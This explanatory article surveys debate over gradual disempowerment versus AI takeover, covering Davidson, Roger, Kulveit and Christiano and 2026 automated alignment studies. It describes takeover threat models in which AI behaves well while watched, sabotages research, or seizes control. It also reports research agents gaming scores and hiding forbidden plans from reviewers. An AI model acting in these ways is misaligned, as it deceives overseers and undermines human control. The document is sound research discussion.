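# Objections from Takeover-Focused Alignment Researchers to Prioritizing Gradual Disempowerment

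## The gradual disempowerment argument and the researchers who doubt it

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human labour and judgement, without AI systems coordinating to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues introduced the concept in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that this loss could become permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction.

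Most research on catastrophic risk from AI focuses on a different danger, that AI systems with their own goals will deceive people and take control. Several researchers who work on that danger were unconvinced by the new argument about gradual disempowerment. They accept much of it, including the claim that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. But they doubt that everyone would lose power unless the AI itself were working against its users, and they doubt that scarce research effort should move to the problem.

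### Why it matters that people are useful

Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because these systems could not run without them. People influence them openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them simply by being needed, since a ministry needs clerks willing to process its orders and a firm needs staff and customers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more than people realise, and that it is hard to see because no society has ever done without it.

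They call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, whether it is a chatbot or a national economy. They do not claim that present institutions are just. States have confiscated property and organised genocides while depending on human labour. But that dependence limited how badly a system could serve people, since one that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

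If AI did nearly all the work of workers, officials, soldiers and artists, and did it better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer depend on people or face the pressure that kept them roughly on the side of the people inside them. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI would collect those rewards more efficiently than people did. All of this could happen without any AI system wanting power.

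### The economy, culture and the state

The economy depends on people as both workers and consumers, and wages link the two roles. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so people account for most of the demand and much of the supply. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas gain by providing it, and because she has earned money by being useful to others. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, which freed people to do harder ones. A person still had to know which sum to do on a calculator. AI could take over the harder tasks too, and most income would then no longer go to workers.

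Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A firm that requires human review of every investment or choice of supplier will lose ground to one that lets AI decide. Employers and students who see automation coming will invest less in human skills, which speeds automation up. In the paper's simplified model, adapted from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while automation is partial and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, early wage gains would be weak evidence about what follows.

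*Gradual Disempowerment* separates two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on shares or state payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. The figures on wages and spending show how much people matter to the economy today. Critics stress that these figures don't establish whether income would ever leave human hands, since people own the machines.

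Culture, which the paper defines broadly to include beliefs, practices, values, art and media, has always needed people to sustain and spread it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to vanish when their community lost out to others, which limited the damage any idea could do. AI systems that write, recommend and eventually consume most content would remove that limit, because an idea could then spread from machine to machine whatever its effect on people.

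The paper's example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from unrelated companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The authors concede that the harm was small. Users also shared the original conversations out of fascination, so the case falls short of a culture that runs without people.

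States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper draws on the social scientist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive government to that need, since a state that wanted skilled workers and a willing army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. AI would make states less dependent on people in each of these roles. A government could live on taxes from AI profits, put down unrest with automated surveillance and weapons instead of soldiers who might refuse orders, and run on laws that AI systems draft and interpret in terms few citizens can follow. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on how the country is governed.

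The closest real case, and the argument's most concrete historical evidence, is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil or similar income and can listen less to citizens it barely taxes. A rentier state still recruits its police from the population, and its rulers and their allies do very well. It is good evidence that most citizens can lose influence when a government stops needing their money, but it gives no example of rulers losing influence too, which is the other part of the conclusion.

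### How a loss in one system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can run in any direction, so governments may fail to regulate companies and public opinion may fail to restrain governments. In their example, a company that profits from replacing staff with AI has a reason to lobby for laws that permit more replacement and to persuade the public to welcome it, and it can use the extra profits to fund both. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let it replace more people, which increases its economic power again. There is a precedent in the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes.

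Attempts to fix the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer relies on them. This turns an economic problem into a political one while AI is also weakening the state.

Kulveit took this up in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), after many conversations in which he thought people kept moving the difficulty somewhere else. When asked about jobs, they answered that the state would redistribute. When asked about the state, they pointed to democratic culture, and when asked about culture, they went back to economics or regulation. He grants that each answer is reasonable alone, but argues that people's declining usefulness weakens all of these safeguards at once. This is a fair reply to anyone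 who relies on a single safeguard, but it is less convincing against someone who thinks the pressures are weak everywhere, which is closer to what the main objectors believe.

### The contrast with AI takeover

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems deliberately gain control against human wishes, by force, deception or both. In the standard story, an AI system behaves well while it is weak and under observation, then suddenly seizes control once it has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can resist it. Afterwards, people are dead or powerless in a world run for purposes they did not choose.

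In the gradual scenario, managers, ministers, voters and consumers give up control through choices that each look sensible locally, such as adopting a faster system or dropping a slow approval step. These choices add up over years, and there may be no day on which anybody could say that control had passed. The outcome could be as bad as a takeover, or it could look like prosperity for a long time, with output soaring while less and less of it reflected what people wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator sympathetic to the argument, treats this scenario as the default. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects people to voluntarily hand AI more and more power, even if developers succeed in aligning it to its users.

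A critique from August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*, still distinguishes accounts of gradual disempowerment from conventional ones, in which AI systems rapidly seize control. But the two dangers can coexist. Kulveit calls the risk of a sudden loss of control real and unacceptably high, and says that gradual disempowerment matters most in worlds where a sudden loss has not happened first. He adds that the slow process makes coups more likely.

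### What it means for an AI to be aligned

The objections rely on intent alignment, a narrower sense of alignment than the one Kulveit and colleagues apply to whole societies. An AI is intent-aligned when it tries to do what its principal, the person or institution directing it, wants.

An AI agent that orders supplies for a bakery owner is intent-aligned if it is trying to order what she wants. It can misjudge the demand for rye bread and still be intent-aligned, because the term describes what the agent is trying to do, not how competent it is. It would not be intent-aligned if it quietly steered her towards a supplier that paid the agent's maker a commission. Intent alignment between one AI system and one human principal, as in this example, is called single-single alignment.

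If every baker in town has such an agent, the shops whose agents set prices and hire staff without asking will run more cheaply, so the other bakers will hand over more decisions to keep up. After some years, no baker will know why her flour comes from a particular supplier, or be able to take back control of her business without losing it. On the gradual disempowerment view, the bakers as a group may then have lost something each of them wanted to keep, even though every agent did what its owner asked. A sceptic answers that the bakers own the shops and collect the profits, and that any of them could have asked her agent at the start where this was heading and what to do about it.

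The alignment tax is the speed, money or capability that someone gives up by using aligned AI instead of the most competitive AI. If an honest ordering agent costs the baker twice as much as an unscrupulous one, competition may push her towards the unscrupulous one however much she dislikes it.

### The people and the texts

Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas contributed equally to the paper. In 2025 Kulveit worked in the ACS research group at Charles University in Prague and Douglas at Telic Research. Their co-authors include two machine-learning academics, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and the Mila institute, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. Duvenaud had earlier led a team at the AI company Anthropic. The other co-authors are Nora Ammann, of the British research agency ARIA, and Deger Turan, of the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus.

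Ryan Greenblatt, the most quoted of the sceptics, works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be working against their users. He doubts that the scenario is plausible if developers solve single-single alignment with a minimal alignment tax, though he said so before reading the paper in detail. He worries about people using AI to grab power, but regards that as a different problem with different remedies. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agrees that society's good treatment of people probably depends on their labour and thinking. He expects power to end up with a few humans or plainly misaligned AI, rather than everybody being disempowered, and he asked for one concrete story in which each step is believable.

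Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, worries about AI-enabled coups as much as about takeover. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a person or small group using AI. It is one route to power concentration, in which a small group of humans gains most of the power while everyone else loses it. In his notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that gradual disempowerment is a useful way to think about misalignment and power concentration, but not an important separate risk. He calls the notes very rough and says they took a couple of days. He also tries to build the best case for the opposing view, and finds it more convincing than he had expected.

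Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argued in support of the sceptics that people who dislike where things are going can ask an aligned AI how to change course. In the same comment, he argued that an AI that faithfully serves people who lack foresight may not give them any more of it. He left the question unsettled.

*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared on 28 January 2025. When Kulveit (2025) cross-posted it to a forum two days later, Matthew Barnett raised a separate challenge, asking whether a peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing, as many people now judge the decline of the aristocracy to have been. Kulveit's follow-up came on 2 February, and Davidson's notes in the middle of the year. The International Conference on Machine Learning, held from 13 to 19 July, included a version with the same core argument and a blunter title, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas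 and colleagues, 2025), which declares that humanity "faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment". The January paper had proposed remedies, from measuring human influence to strengthening it, but admitted that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

The case against giving the problem priority consists of these objections:

- The scenario is AI misalignment under another name, and Paul Christiano described much of it in 2019.
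- Some humans would keep the power, so the danger is oligarchy or dictatorship.
- Competition would cost people some influence once, without wearing it away continually.
- Aligned AI would warn people in time and help them coordinate.
- Later and more capable AI can deal with the problem as it emerges.
- If AI improves fast enough, takeover comes first.
- An extra researcher does more good working against takeover.

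## The objection that the scenario is misalignment under another name

Davidson turned this objection into a test. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he writes that he has heard no account of gradual disempowerment that meets all of these conditions:

- it does not rely crucially on misaligned AI;
- it takes power from all humans instead of leaving it with a few;
- it is about as plausible as power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup.

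The test rests on a dilemma. If the AI in the scenario isn't aligned with the people who direct it, the harm comes from misalignment, which researchers already work on. If it is aligned with them, those people keep their power, and the danger is that too few people hold it.

Davidson's own position is less strict than the dilemma. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. So his objection depends mostly on the plausibility condition, and he offers no calculation for it. A tenth of a large risk can also be large. Someone who puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 20% would, by the same ratio, put the chance of everyone losing power in this way at 2%.

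Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that Davidson was judging the scenario by the wrong standard. He argued that it has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, but need not match the worst risks. Davidson called this fair and edited his post to qualify the claim. Comparing the risks still matters for deciding what the next researcher should work on, but it can't show that this risk is unreal.

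He also grants that one version is distinct from the takeover story even though it relies on misalignment. In this version, called intermediate misalignment, AI does not seek power but keeps serving its users imperfectly. He calls it "distinct and interesting and worth some consideration", though he is not convinced that it is plausible. Much of the argument is therefore about how well aligned an AI must be before it no longer counts as misaligned, and whether AI could stay in the intermediate range for long.

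### What "aligned" has to mean

Kulveit replied to Davidson that the debate needed a clearer definition of misalignment, and offered two definitions of alignment. Under the weaker one, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. Kulveit says the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that meets this definition, and that they don't end with a few humans in charge. Under the stronger one, an aligned AI carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit accepts the objection if Davidson means the stronger definition.

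The baker with an ordering agent shows how much the two accounts differ. She wants her shop to earn more, but she also wants to keep understanding her business, and these wants conflict whenever handing over a decision would raise profits. An agent that chooses profit each time does something she wants, and she approves whenever she checks the shop's finances. It is aligned by the modest standard but may not be by the demanding one, since she might never have chosen the situation those decisions left her in. Kulveit and Davidson could agree on every fact about the shop and still disagree about whether the story relies on misalignment.

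On the demanding account, an aligned AI secures what humanity would want on reflection, so nearly any bad future with AI in it counts as a failure of alignment. This makes the sceptics' objection true by definition, but no longer useful for identifying which work would prevent the bad future. Greenblatt avoids this problem because his claim concerns only single-single alignment with a minimal alignment tax.

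Davidson disagreed with Kulveit. If AI met even the modest standard, he would worry about gradual disempowerment much less than about power-seeking AI. Another commenter pointed out that the comparison was lopsided, since AI aligned that well would hardly be seeking power either. Davidson accepted the commenter's rewording: if gradual disempowerment threatened only in worlds where AI was that good, it would worry him less overall than power-seeking AI does. He was less sure about AI that resolved its developer's conflicting wants badly and hid the fact. If it resolved them about as well as a fairly competent person would, he would be much less worried. The disagreement about the word thus comes down to how well an AI handles cases where its principal wants two incompatible things.

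GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, tried to show that the scenario could happen even if AI is modestly aligned. Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit mentored the project that produced the post. It assumes that developers can build even very powerful AI that shuts down when asked and tries, at least to an extent, to do what its principals want. It then describes eight ways people might still permanently lose all influence.

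Two of GideonF's eight stories fail Davidson's test. In the first, a few principals end up with power, and in the second, a misaligned AI takes over because the method that aligned early systems fails on later ones. The other six do better. Principals might give up the off-switch because they come to see AI systems as beings with moral claims or as worthy successors, or because they fear that a rival would press it. Legislators might grant AI systems a right not to be shut down. So much might depend on AI that nobody dares to switch it off, or organisations that ever use their veto might lose out to those that never do. Most of these stories need no AI that wants power, and they leave no group of humans in charge. But GideonF attaches no probabilities to them, so they don't change Davidson's guess about likelihood.

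Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. He says people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to an aligned AI that is better on each count. GideonF defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, so even a handoff to a wise and kind AI would count. Davidson would ask whether people were well served afterwards. Someone who values the ability to change course for its own sake will side with GideonF, and evidence about how well AI behaves can't settle the disagreement.

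### Christiano's two scenarios

The claim that the idea is old rests mainly on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an alignment researcher, described two connected ways things could go wrong and presented both as what to expect "if we fail to solve intent alignment", so by his own account they are stories about misalignment.

Christiano's first story, which he calls "going out with a whimper", begins with a difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaigner can find out by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether a vote for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals. Police forces get better at reducing reported crime, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing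 complaints. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. People do get richer for a while, and any country that slows down falls behind. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the second story, "going out with a bang", some of the systems that come out of training seek influence. They are hard to weed out because behaving well is a good way to gain influence, so they score as highly as systems that simply do the job. They stay useful and harmless until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack leaves people so vulnerable that they could not recover if many automated systems failed together. The systems then stop cooperating.

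Christiano's "whimper" scenario has much in common with *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues published six years later, including competition between states, misleading prosperity and the lack of a clear turning point. But the causes differ. Christiano's AI systems deceive the people they serve because their training rewards deception. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI can do as its users ask, and the harm comes from institutions that no longer need people.

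The sceptics disagree about how much that difference matters. Davidson regards the intermediate version as similar to the whimper, perhaps with somewhat better alignment. Greenblatt thinks the difference is important, and he doubts the paper's story even if alignment remains unsolved. One commenter asked Kulveit whether the AI in Christiano's story is substantially less aligned than his modest standard requires. The answer depends on what "approves" means, because the misled investor approves of her adviser but would stop if she understood what it was doing.

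Greenblatt also found that the paper wrongly cited Christiano as having argued that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. The bang Christiano describes is a sudden loss of control. As Greenblatt reads him, Christiano was mostly arguing against the narrower idea that AI capabilities would jump fast enough to surprise even the developers. His scenario included a sudden takeover by AI that everyone already knew was powerful.

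In the discussion below *What failure looks like*, Christiano agreed that a takeover by robot armies would follow soon after the whimper of his first story, perhaps within about a year, and that the story was misleading on this point. He had focused on the quiet phase because he thought it held the last chances to avoid disaster. His 2019 post is therefore a precedent for the mechanism of slow loss, but not for a world that stays in that condition for decades.

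### Whether partial misalignment could last

Davidson says that egregiously misaligned AI would pose the familiar danger of takeover, and he thinks the threat would disappear if AI were very well aligned. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when alignment falls between these extremes, and he doubts that AI would stay in that range.

The argument starts from the premise that people will put millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, running at more than 100 times human speed, for the years that gradual disempowerment takes to unfold. Over five years, each copy would get 500 years of thinking time, and a million copies would get 500 million years in total.

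Davidson expects this effort to end in one of two ways. If the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, they produce better-aligned systems, which make more progress, and this repeats until little misalignment remains. If they are too misaligned for that, they make little progress. Perhaps they are sabotaging the work while pretending to help, which is the takeover scenario. Or perhaps they do whatever earns their reward and have no interest in the larger problem. In that case they aren't hiding anything, so Davidson thinks people would probably notice. People might then fix the problem, or their attempts might produce an AI that does seek power. A commenter on Christiano's post had argued similarly that fairly aligned AI would immediately start working on making more aligned AI, and that people who had lost the ability to reverse course would go on to lose nearly everything.

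The 500 years overstate how much research could be done, because thinking is only part of research. A week-long experiment takes a week at any thinking speed, which is equivalent to nearly two years for a system running at 100 times human speed. Five years leave room for about 260 week-long experiments one after another, compared with almost 88,000 half-hour ones. More copies can run more experiments in parallel, given the computing power, but they can't shorten a chain in which each experiment depends on the last. The speed of the feedback loop therefore depends on how long it takes to find out whether a fix has worked.

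Davidson raises difficulties of his own. Outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI an objective that captures what people actually want, might stay hard however much labour goes into it, since it is difficult to know what someone would want on reflection, especially in a very complicated world. Aligned AI might keep costing more than less aligned AI. The problem might also get harder as AI becomes more capable and does more complex work, while a shrinking share of the economy goes towards solving it. If the difficulty grows as fast as the research output, AI stays partly misaligned indefinitely.

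He sketches what that would look like. About 20 leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for particular markets. Customers reward whatever gives them an advantage over other people. Over time they come to think it acceptable for AI to spend some resources on its own aims, and they adopt beliefs that justify this. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use AI that keeps more than 99% of the value for itself and returns the rest to its owner.

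Davidson finds this coherent but unlikely. He notes that cultures often change radically because an older generation dies, and in this future older people would not die. A coauthor of the paper replied that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they stop working and drift away from the places where culture is made, and the paper predicts the same for nearly everybody. This is a good reply to the point about generations, but it doesn't show that the alignment research would fail.

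### What automated alignment research has achieved

The self-improving loop was a conjecture when Davidson wrote his notes in 2025, but researchers have since tried early versions of it. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced several safety failures in language models with minimal human help, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Anthropic found that they outperformed human researchers.

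The fullest test came in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models. The list included deception, power seeking and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would study the literature, propose a training method, run it for about half an hour on a single processor and send the result to a separate evaluator. On each benchmark the evaluator calculated how much of the safety gap the method had closed:

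closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, would have closed three-quarters of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. The mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by improving only one. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

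The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap according to Anthropic. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for seven of the failures. On each of the seven, the agents surpassed the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

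The comparison with people overstates the agents' advantage. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also had a single attempt, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

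One part of the study comes close to Davidson's loop. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on aligning an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet was only slightly less capable than Opus, scoring 156 against 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the result covers only the ten failures. Even so, a weaker model closed most of the measured safety gap in a stronger one, using around 2,400 training examples.

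This is evidence for the optimistic half of Davidson's argument, but only about failures that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues, who have built a working version of the loop, warn that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also expect harder failures to show up only in work that lasts for days, which would make each test slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That is close to Davidson's worry about a problem that grows with the systems.

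The intermediate misalignment that Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on is mostly hard to measure. A test lasting seconds can catch an assistant that goes along with a user's false belief, but it is difficult to imagine a half-hour experiment that would catch one whose advice, followed for ten years, leaves the user less able to run her own affairs.

The study also found mild misalignment in the AI agents doing the research. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. In Davidson's two outcomes, AI is either aligned enough to make progress or too misaligned to make much. These agents occasionally cheated but still produced good work, so mild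 misalignment and useful alignment research can coexist, at least at this level.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an outcome that Davidson's notes leave out. The AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging anything, but they produce plenty of convincing-looking work with errors that nobody catches.

They trace the errors to tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a far more capable model. Training on human approval then favours the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

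More evidence helps less than it seems to, because the pieces share assumptions. Suppose five checks each have a one in five chance of passing a misaligned model. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five pass it is one in 3,125. If they all share the same blind spot, it is still one in five. Copies of one AI share weights and training data, so they may well share blind spots, and Davidson's millions of researchers may amount to far fewer independent ones. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the work to become harder to supervise as the systems become more capable.

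Their argument helps the proponents less than it seems to. They fear that developers will deploy a scheming AI in the belief that it is safe, which is again a takeover risk. The argument weakens Davidson's claim that people would notice a stalled alignment effort, but it gives little reason to think that AI would settle at a mild level of misalignment. On present evidence, the instability argument is persuasive for failures that can be tested quickly but unproven for the slow failures that gradual disempowerment depends on.

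### How much the condition concedes

Krueger's main reply was that relying on misalignment is "an extremely weak condition". He argued that current systems are not aligned and that the race between AI developers shows the dynamics of gradual disempowerment are already at work. Evidence from 2026 supports his claim about current systems. Anthropic, assessing cybersecurity incidents, wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", though it also found that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time, an encouraging trend. Its researchers have also reported that teams of AI agents find more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, which gives firms a reason to prefer teams despite their weaker alignment.

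That answers the objection that the scenario is improbable because it needs misaligned AI, but not the objection that alignment research is therefore the remedy. Krueger has two further arguments against the latter. He argues that nobody can assume alignment will be solved, so a problem can still matter even if solving alignment would remove it. He also expects the alignment tax to be large, so developers who know how to build aligned AI may still deploy AI that isn't aligned.

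He gives an example of how this could happen with AI that faithfully serves its user. The AI offers to build a successor that will make the user win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the user accepts. If every generation takes the same gamble, and the gambles are independent, the chance that every successor is aligned falls below half after seven generations. Checking for alignment also costs money. Krueger argues that it is irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned AI without strong assurance, and that those who skip the checks will get ahead.

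Davidson accepted a good part of this. He agreed that ordinary economic competition would push culture towards handing decisions to AI, and that handing them to sufficiently misaligned AI would be disastrous. He thought the argument was better described as "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI" than as an interplay of economy, culture and state, but said he accepted it. The remaining disagreement is largely about the size of the alignment tax. Greenblatt assumed it would be minimal when he raised his doubts, while Krueger thinks it won't be.

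David Manheim agreed with much of the paper but made another version of this objection. He argued that people have long been losing influence to bureaucracies and corporations that were never well aligned with them. One of his examples is an economy that pursues GDP and ignores the gap between rich and poor. In his view, AI would continue this trend until it removed the last humans from decisions, and that final step would be a traditional alignment failure, or a failure of corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to accept correction. He also objected that the paper's remedies try to keep people involved in decisions, which does little good if increasingly powerful misaligned systems are otherwise in charge.

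One of the authors replied that the paper does explain what changes, which is that an automated bureaucracy no longer depends on what its staff can think of and will agree to do. Krueger's view of the history is closer to Manheim's. In a comment on GideonF's post, he said he sees gradual disempowerment as a continuation of older trends, and contrasted this with Duvenaud's emphasis on the moment when people become redundant.

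Manheim's description of the last step seems right for any version in which AI ends up pursuing goals that no human holds. But how much harm misalignment does depends on whether people are still needed. A commenter on Davidson's post observed that if people remained economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might stop short of catastrophe. On this account, the harm comes from both misalignment and people no longer being needed, and alignment research addresses only the first. Someone could accept every condition in Davidson's test and still have a reason to study the second.

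## The objection that some humans would keep the power

The other half of Davidson's dilemma concerns aligned AI, which he expects to leave power with the shareholders, executives and officials who direct it. Everyone would lose power only if these people lost it too, and Davidson and Roger both found little argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that they would.

### Roger's three conditions

In a long comment on the paper, Roger named three properties that he expects the world to keep while AI spreads through it:

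- AI systems will be well enough aligned that their makers can easily stop them from lying egregiously or tampering with measurements, if the makers want to.
- No powerful society will give highly productive AI systems strong rights, above all property rights, until it is fairly confident that they share human values.
- Countries won't reach the point where a war that could well destroy humanity looks like a good idea to them.

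If all three hold, Roger argues, the owners of capital will still be human, will know what their AI systems are doing and can put them to other uses. Politicians can see bad results and change the system that produces them. He concedes that a society that lost any of these properties would struggle to recover it, because of the feedback loops the paper describes. He also admits that ruling out a global war might amount to assuming his conclusion.

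Roger wasn't certain of the first property either. He put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%, and the chance of egregious lying without scheming at perhaps 10%. Together these make the chance that the first property fails nearly 30%. But that failure would be misalignment, so it doesn't support the idea that everyone could lose power to aligned AI. He concluded that it may be better to work on keeping the three properties than on anything more "systemic".

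Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper, accepted much of this. He agreed about lying and war but said that neither was decisive for him, because businesses do much of their harm through ruthless optimisation and technically true manipulation. He disagreed about rights. He didn't expect the law to grant them to AI systems early, but he expected the systems to gain something similar in practice, since companies and governments have reasons to let AI make decisions and will find it hard to oversee. He thought the lack of rights would matter most and would be the first of these properties to give way.

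Another commenter described how an AI could do without formal rights. A willing person could lend it a bank account and a legal identity, or it could manage assets for owners who no longer pay attention because they are happy with the returns.

Douglas added that owners already commonly pay little attention to their companies. He has little idea what the companies he holds shares in are doing, and he suspects that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their firms. Roger replied that this hardly harms investors, because companies mostly serve their shareholders' interests anyway. He expected AI-run companies to also return most of their surplus to shareholders, who could spend it on art or on filling the world with happy lizards. He asked how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out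 that people were starving while the state built gold statues for AI gods.

Douglas's account doesn't answer the question about shareholders. Douglas explains how people might lose track of what their companies do, but shareholders who lose track of a company still receive its dividends. Anyone who wants to answer Roger has to explain how the money would stop reaching people.

### Davidson's argument about income

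In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson makes the fullest case that people would keep receiving income. He accepts that they will no longer earn wages, but income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of land, machines and computing power. If AI systems do all the work without pay, all income goes to these owners, who are human. Davidson sees no reason why competition would push people to let AI own capital, since someone who wants to compete can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and keep the proceeds.

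People might still pay AI systems, perhaps because they come to sympathise with them. Davidson expects those wages to fall to subsistence level, which for an AI is the cost of the computing power it runs on. As long as a copy can earn more than it costs to run, somebody has a reason to run another, and manufacturers can build chips much faster than people can raise children. The new copies compete for the same work until the wage barely covers the cost. An AI earning that wage spends everything on computing power and can't save, so human owners' spending still determines what the economy produces.

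If AI systems earned more than this, Davidson's answer is to tax them. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which AI systems earn 30 and people receive 70 from their property. A 50% tax on the AI income raises 15, and people end up with 85. More generally, if AI earns a share *a* of all income and the state taxes that share at rate *t* and gives the money to people, they receive

human share = (1 − a) + t × a

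At a tax rate of 50%, people's share of income never falls below half, however much AI earns. Davidson suggests a rate above 50%, which would guarantee people more than half. The table shows how an income of 100 is divided at a 50% rate as AI earns more of it.

| AI earns | People's income from property | People's income from the tax | People's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
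| 90 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

People keep more than half of the income in every row, but a growing share of it comes through the state. If the government stopped passing on the tax when AI earned 30, people's income would fall from 85 to 70. If it stopped when AI earned 90, their income would fall from 55 to 10.

The totals also don't show how unequally people might share the money. Suppose the economy in the first row has 100 people, ten of whom own all the property, and the state divides the tax equally among everyone. Each owner receives 7.15 and each of the other ninety receives 0.15. Together, people have 85% of the income, yet most of them live on a small government payment. Davidson doesn't dispute this. He expects only a small fraction of people to own capital, and he says the economics points strongly towards concentration of economic power among humans.

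### Where the money could leak out

A commenter on Davidson's notes argued that the step about subsistence wages would also imply that monkeys have nothing to fear from people, since people would multiply until they lived at subsistence. Davidson answered that no part of the human economy is set up to serve monkeys, whereas the AI economy would produce things for people. The commenter then compared AI systems with companies. Competition pushes a company's revenue towards its costs, but some companies still earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size or networks. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence, though he thought they might come close. Some AI systems could therefore accumulate property, so his argument also needs the tax.

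The commenter also doubted that the tax would work, because companies are already difficult to tax and AI systems could form legal organisations that make it hard to distinguish consumption, trade, employment and investment. Davidson called this a distinctive and interesting way for the economy to shift towards what AI prefers. He noted that it would avoid the tax and could happen even if nobody paid AI systems anything.

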